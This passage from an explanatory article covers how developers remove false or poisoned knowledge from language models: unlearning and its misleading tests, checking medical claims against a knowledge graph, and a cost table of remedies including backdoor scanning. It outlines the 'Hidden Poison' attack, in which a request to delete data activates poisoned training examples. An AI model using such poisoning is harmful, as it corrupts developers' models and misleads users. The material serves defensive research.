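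GPT-2 is small and old, and a study of film reviews can't show how a large assistant would forget a false boiling point. Still, studies of image models had similar results. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that no method completely removed the effect of swapped labels, though some reduced it. *MUBox* (2025) also supplied the poisoned examples, and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack.

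Developers rarely have a complete list of the bad training examples. When the list is incomplete, some newer methods for image networks do better than retraining. They weaken the parameters that the known poison relies on, which also weakens the effect of undiscovered examples with the same trigger. It is less clear that these methods would work for false articles that share no trigger.

Deleting data can also be risky. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack in which someone adds poisoned pictures to the training data, along with others that cancel their effect. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the second group, and the poisoned pictures take effect.

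### When the right answer returns

A repaired model can pass the obvious test, answering the original question correctly, and still fail a related task. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models named the right capitals but then did no better than chance in the capitals game.

Tests of unlearning can mislead in the same way. Researchers often check whether a model still has an unusually low loss on the deleted examples, which would suggest that it remembers them. By this test, most of the eight methods seemed to work. Pawelczyk and colleagues then tried a more sensitive one. They added random noise ξ to some training examples, kept a record of it, and after unlearning calculated

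$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert}$$

where ε is the noise's standard deviation and *g* measures how the model's loss changes with each part of the input. If the model had truly forgotten the noisy examples, *I* would average zero. It didn't, so traces remained. These traces hardly affect the model's answers and matter more for privacy than for truth, but they show that a model can pass the usual test without being equivalent to a retrained one. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that even after models had unlearned clean examples, they recognised slightly altered versions more often than retrained models did.

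A better test compares the repaired model with one that never learned the falsehood. Both models answer the original question, reworded versions of it, and questions about what follows from the answer, and both make decisions that depend on it. Training the second model would cost as much as retraining the first, so developers can realistically make this comparison only on small models.

### Checking medical claims against a graph

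Another option is to leave the model unchanged and check its answers before anyone reads them. Alber and colleagues did this with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between 21,706 medical concepts.

GPT-4 extracts each medical claim from a passage as a triplet, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". A smaller model turns the triplet's parts into vectors and finds the nearest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the resulting triplet, the claim passes. Otherwise it counts as possible misinformation. Denials need an extra step because the matching tends to ignore "not". For "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", the software looks up the positive claim, fails to find it, and reverses the verdict, so the denial passes.

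The system caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages. Alber and colleagues don't give the rate of false alarms, but one can work it out from their other figures. Precision, the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, was 80.3 per cent, and the system judged 78.1 per cent of all passages correctly. If *h* is the share of harmful passages in the test, then

$$\text{missed} = 0.081h, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 0.919h\left(\frac{1}{0.803} - 1\right) \approx 0.226h$$

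Together these make up the 21.9 per cent of wrong verdicts, so *h* is about 0.71. About 29 per cent of all passages were therefore harmless, and about 16 per cent were false alarms, so the system flagged roughly 56 per cent of the harmless passages. The same calculation gives about 22 per cent for a version labelled "manual", in which people apparently extracted the claims.

These rates would be hard to accept in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the automatic system would catch about 92 of them but also flag more than 5,500 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

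Many of the errors probably come from extracting claims and from gaps in the graph. When Alber and colleagues tested the system on claims from the graph itself, mixed with scrambled ones, it classified 99.4 per cent correctly. They also tried UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies that contains only about 11 per cent of true, harmless relationships. With UMLS, the system caught 91.9 per cent of the false claims, compared with 81.3 per cent before, but only because it rejected nearly everything. A high detection rate can therefore be a sign of a poor graph. Gaps also let some falsehoods through. If the graph doesn't record that a vaccine prevents a disease, the system will accept the false claim that the vaccine doesn't prevent it.

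The graph has to be right as well as complete. An algorithm compiled it from PubMed's papers and abstracts, which also supplied most of the medical text in the model's training data. Published papers cited the fake studies of bixonimania, an invented disease, so a disease like that could in principle enter both the model and the graph meant to check it.

### Cost and coverage

The best choice depends on how much the developer has found out.

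| Method | Cost | A known false fact | A suspected source | Unknown corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The whole of training | Works if the developer can find the documents | Removes the source's influence completely | Nothing to delete |
| Further training on the truth | Perhaps a few million tokens per fact | Can restore the answer, but decisions may stay wrong | Requires checking the source's claims | Little effect on rare subjects or triggers |
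| Fact editing | Very low per fact | Changes the answer, often not its consequences | Impractical for many claims | Nothing to edit |
| Unlearning | Up to 10% of training in the tests | Requires the documents | Partial and hard to predict | Nothing to forget |
| Backdoor scanning | Hundreds of generated texts, then tests of candidates | No help without a trigger | No help without a trigger | Finds many fixed triggers |
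| Screening answers | Extra computation for every answer | Works if the reference covers it | Works for claims the reference covers | Same limit, with many false alarms |

Developers who suspect a source could plan ahead to reduce the retraining needed to remove it. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021 splitting the training data among several models, so that deleting a document means retraining only the model that learned from it. If developers keep each publisher's documents together, removing a publisher affects just one model. But large language models lose too much ability when each part learns from only a fraction of the data. It is more practical to save copies of the model during training and add doubtful sources late. If a source turns out to be false, the developer can return to a copy saved before the model learned from it and repeat only the training after that point.
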